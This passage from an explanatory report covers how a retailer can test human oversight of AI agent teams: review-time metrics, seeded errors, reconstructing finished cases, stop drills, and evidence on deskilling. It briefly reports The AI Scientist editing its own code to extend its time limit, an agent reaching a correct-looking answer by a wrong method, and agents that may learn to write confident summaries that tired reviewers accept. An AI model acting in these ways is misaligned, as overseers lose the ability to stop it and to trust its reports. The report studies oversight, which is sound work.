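| Override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change | Reviewers who have stopped disagreeing with the agents | Whether the agents have improved instead |
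| Seeded errors | A fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Unhurried second review of the same cases | Real errors that the normal review let through | Errors that the case record hides from both reviewers |
| Reconstruction of a finished workflow | Gaps in the records, and right answers from a wrong method | Whether reviewers notice problems in time |
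| Drill in stopping agents | Unclear authority, and agents that keep running | Whether anyone would realize that the agents need stopping |

The retailer's software already records review times and overrides, so it can track both daily. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether review times fail to rise with the complexity of the work. If reviewers spend as long on a $600 fraud case as on a $60 late parcel, they are probably not examining the fraud case closely. Another warning sign is that a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

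*Habituation at the Gate* recommends a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer, but such runs also occur by chance. A careful reviewer who handles 50 cases a day and rejects 4% of them would approve 100 in a row about once every 29 working days. With ten such reviewers, the retailer would see a run like this about every three working days. It should recheck some of the cases rather than reprimand the reviewer.

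Review times and override rates become less informative if managers turn them into targets. A reviewer can meet the targets by leaving a case open without reading it, or by rejecting a few proposals at random. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data in performance evaluations.

### A seeded-error test

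In a seeded-error test, a company places known errors in the review stream and measures how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the retailer prepares 40 faulty refund cases, such as one where the agent reports a lost parcel although the courier has a signature. Software adds a random 20 of these cases to the queue at normal load and the other 20 at peak load, and blocks payment on all of them. The reviewers catch 18 of 20 at normal load and 11 of 20 at peak, so the share of errors they miss rises from 10% to 45%.

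Samples of 20 seeded errors give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 70% to 97% at normal load and from 34% to 74% at peak. If load made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so the decline is probably real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 57 percentage points. With 100 seeded errors at each load and the same detection rates, the intervals would narrow to 83–94% and 45–64%.

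If 3% of the retailer's cases were seeded, the team would see 15 a day, which would take an hour of review time. Collecting 100 results at each load would take seven working days. Measuring individual reviewers takes much longer, as airports have found. Airport security software inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

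For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average to reach. Each of the retailer's reviewers would see 1.5 seeded errors a day, so they would need 143 working days to see 214. The retailer should therefore use the test to judge the team's workload, not to rank individual reviewers.

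### Why seeded errors may be easier to catch

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the projected images. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests, so the images measured a relevant skill. But a team that catches 90% of seeded errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

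This may be partly because some projected images look artificial. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible artifacts in one in six images, though these had only a small effect on detection. Screeners may also come to recognize images they have seen before. Average scores in the airport study rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

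Refund errors that an engineer invents may likewise contain obvious contradictions. The retailer should instead use past refunds that later proved wrong and replace them regularly, as it should when testing an AI reviewer. Some of the test cases should also have information missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but they too could overlook an injury that the agent's summary leaves out.

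Errors planted in the review queue test only the reviewers. To test whether agents escalate the right cases, the retailer can have an employee pose as a customer and file a false claim.

### Checking finished cases

In a second review, another person decides the same cases with as much time as they need, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first decision.

This test uses real errors, but they are rare. If 5% of proposals are wrong, a sample of 100 cases contains about five errors. First reviewers who catch 90% of errors would miss 0.5 of them on average, compared with 2.25 for those who catch 55%, and chance could easily produce that difference. Seeded errors therefore measure the detection rate with fewer cases, while the second review shows which real errors get through. The retailer can learn more from a small sample by drawing more of it from busy hours and costly decisions.

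To test its records, the retailer can give the logs of a finished case to someone who did not handle it. That person has to explain what each agent did, what evidence it used and why the customer received the money. The retailer measures how long this takes and how many questions remain unanswered. Reading the logs can take a while even when the task was simple. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

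Reconstruction can expose a bad method behind a correct answer. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. A refund agent could similarly read the wrong customer's order and still pay the right amount, then pay the next customer the wrong amount.

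### Practising a stop

In a stop drill, a manager announces that the toy team's payment agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, and measures the time until the agent's last payment. If the agent makes two payments a minute and it takes half an hour to find somebody with the authority to stop it, 60 payments go out. The retailer should use test accounts for the drill and check that sub-agents stop along with their orchestrator, held payments stay on hold, and the other teams can keep working.

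Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify in advance who may halt agents and revoke their access. The agents must also be unable to control the stop mechanism. When experiments by The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

Many companies may be unprepared for such an emergency. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services writes that organizations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their incident response plans. The investment firm In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants handle a fictional AI system in a high-stakes scenario. Such an exercise can reveal confusion about who makes decisions, but testing whether the agents stop requires a live drill.

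### Whether supervising agents wears down skill

Besides time, reviewers need the skill to judge a case. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI gradually erodes this skill. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, in which automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them with rare, difficult problems they are poorly prepared to handle. A reviewer who no longer handles ordinary claims may get worse at recognizing an unusual one.

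Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers accept without much thought.

Some of the most direct evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors find growths that can become cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of Polish clinics that had begun to use AI routinely. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterward. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

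A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The results are consistent with a small decline among experienced doctors, but a decline as large as the Polish one seems unlikely. However, the two studies used different measures, and 13 doctors is a small sample.

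Randomized experiments give stronger evidence that AI can impair learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant for some of them. That group did worse and gave up more readily on later problems without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm across this series of trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment in which professional software engineers learned to use a new code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

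These experiments concern new or recently practised skills, so they provide stronger evidence for the risk that new reviewers never learn the work than for the risk that experienced ones forget it. The first risk matters more for a retailer that hires people only to review agents than for one that promotes experienced refund staff. None of the studies tested people who supervise groups of agents.

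### Remedies that use up capacity

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to preserve skill and attention:

- **Rotation:** people switch between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI.
- **Deliberate friction:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Work kept for people:** reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

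These remedies take time from a team that may already be overloaded. The retailer's ten reviewers spend 2,000 of their 3,000 available minutes a day on 500 cases, a utilization of 67%. If each reviewer spends 30 minutes a day settling claims without AI, capacity falls to 2,700 minutes. If recording an independent decision also adds 30 seconds to every case, the load rises to 2,250 minutes and utilization to 83%, which the team can still manage. But a team that starts at 90% would end up above 110%, and its backlog would grow. Mitchell and colleagues do not calculate this added time or test how well the remedies work together.

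The retailer can cut the time this takes from 250 minutes a day to 25 by asking for an independent decision only in the 50 most serious cases. Agents do not have to handle the claims that people settle by hand. If an agent works on the same claims separately, the retailer can compare the results, so the practice also serves as a test.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to another objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorize actions within a plan already under way. Experience may still help reviewers learn where agents tend to fail, but it cannot give them more time for each case.

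### Who bears the work of oversight

Passi and Singh argue that companies often make users responsible for agents without giving users the means to supervise them. A user needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, control what it may do and intervene in time. According to their report, developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, because these are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button doesn't help much if the user can't tell when to press it. The user can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others did more to cause.

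Oversight also involves work beyond approvals. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers begin overseeing coding agents when they configure them and plan the work, and continue through verification. A company that counts only review minutes therefore underestimates the load. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and Mitchell and colleagues' paper, so the three papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups.

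Passi and Singh want builders to make agents' work easier to trace and constrain, and they want the organizations that use agents to give overseers time, training and authority. If seeded errors show that the retailer's reviewers miss half the mistakes at peak load, the manager who decides how many agents to run should have to act on the result, because telling the reviewers to be more careful would not fix the cause.

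Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article sets no minimum review time or detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules for barely addressing whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. A company could use the six tests to gather evidence that its overseers can do so.

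An amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover. Ordinary refund agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments could, because the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

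### Warning signs and responses

Each sign in the table can have other causes, so the retailer should check the likely one before it reorganizes anything.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Strategy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The queue grows at peak times and clears afterward | Too little spare capacity | Slack: reviewers on call, and longer deadlines for cases that can wait |
| The oldest case gets older every week | The load is always above capacity | Slack at first, by pausing agents, then self-contained teams and faster reviews |
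| Reviews get shorter although the cases are no simpler, or seeded-error detection falls at peak | Reviewers are hurrying | Slack: a cap on the review work that agents may create |
| Reviewers spend most of their time looking for evidence | The evidence is scattered | Information system: one screen with links to the original records |
| Many cases concern shared budgets or priorities | Teams depend on each other unnecessarily | Self-contained units |
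| The same two teams keep escalating disputes | They have no way to settle them | Lateral link with a named owner, spending limits and sampled review |
| Reviewers almost never override the agents, and unhurried reviewers agree with them | Many of these cases do not need a person | New limits on what agents may do alone, with regular sampling |
| Reviewers miss seeded errors even when the queue is short | Reviewers lack skill, attention or evidence | Training, rotation and practice without AI, and an information system if the evidence is hard to find |
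| Nobody can reconstruct a finished case | Handoffs leave too little information | Information system: standard handoff records and searchable logs |
| Stopping one team also stops others, or fails to stop its sub-agents | The teams are not truly separate | Self-contained units with their own permissions and a tested way to stop each one |
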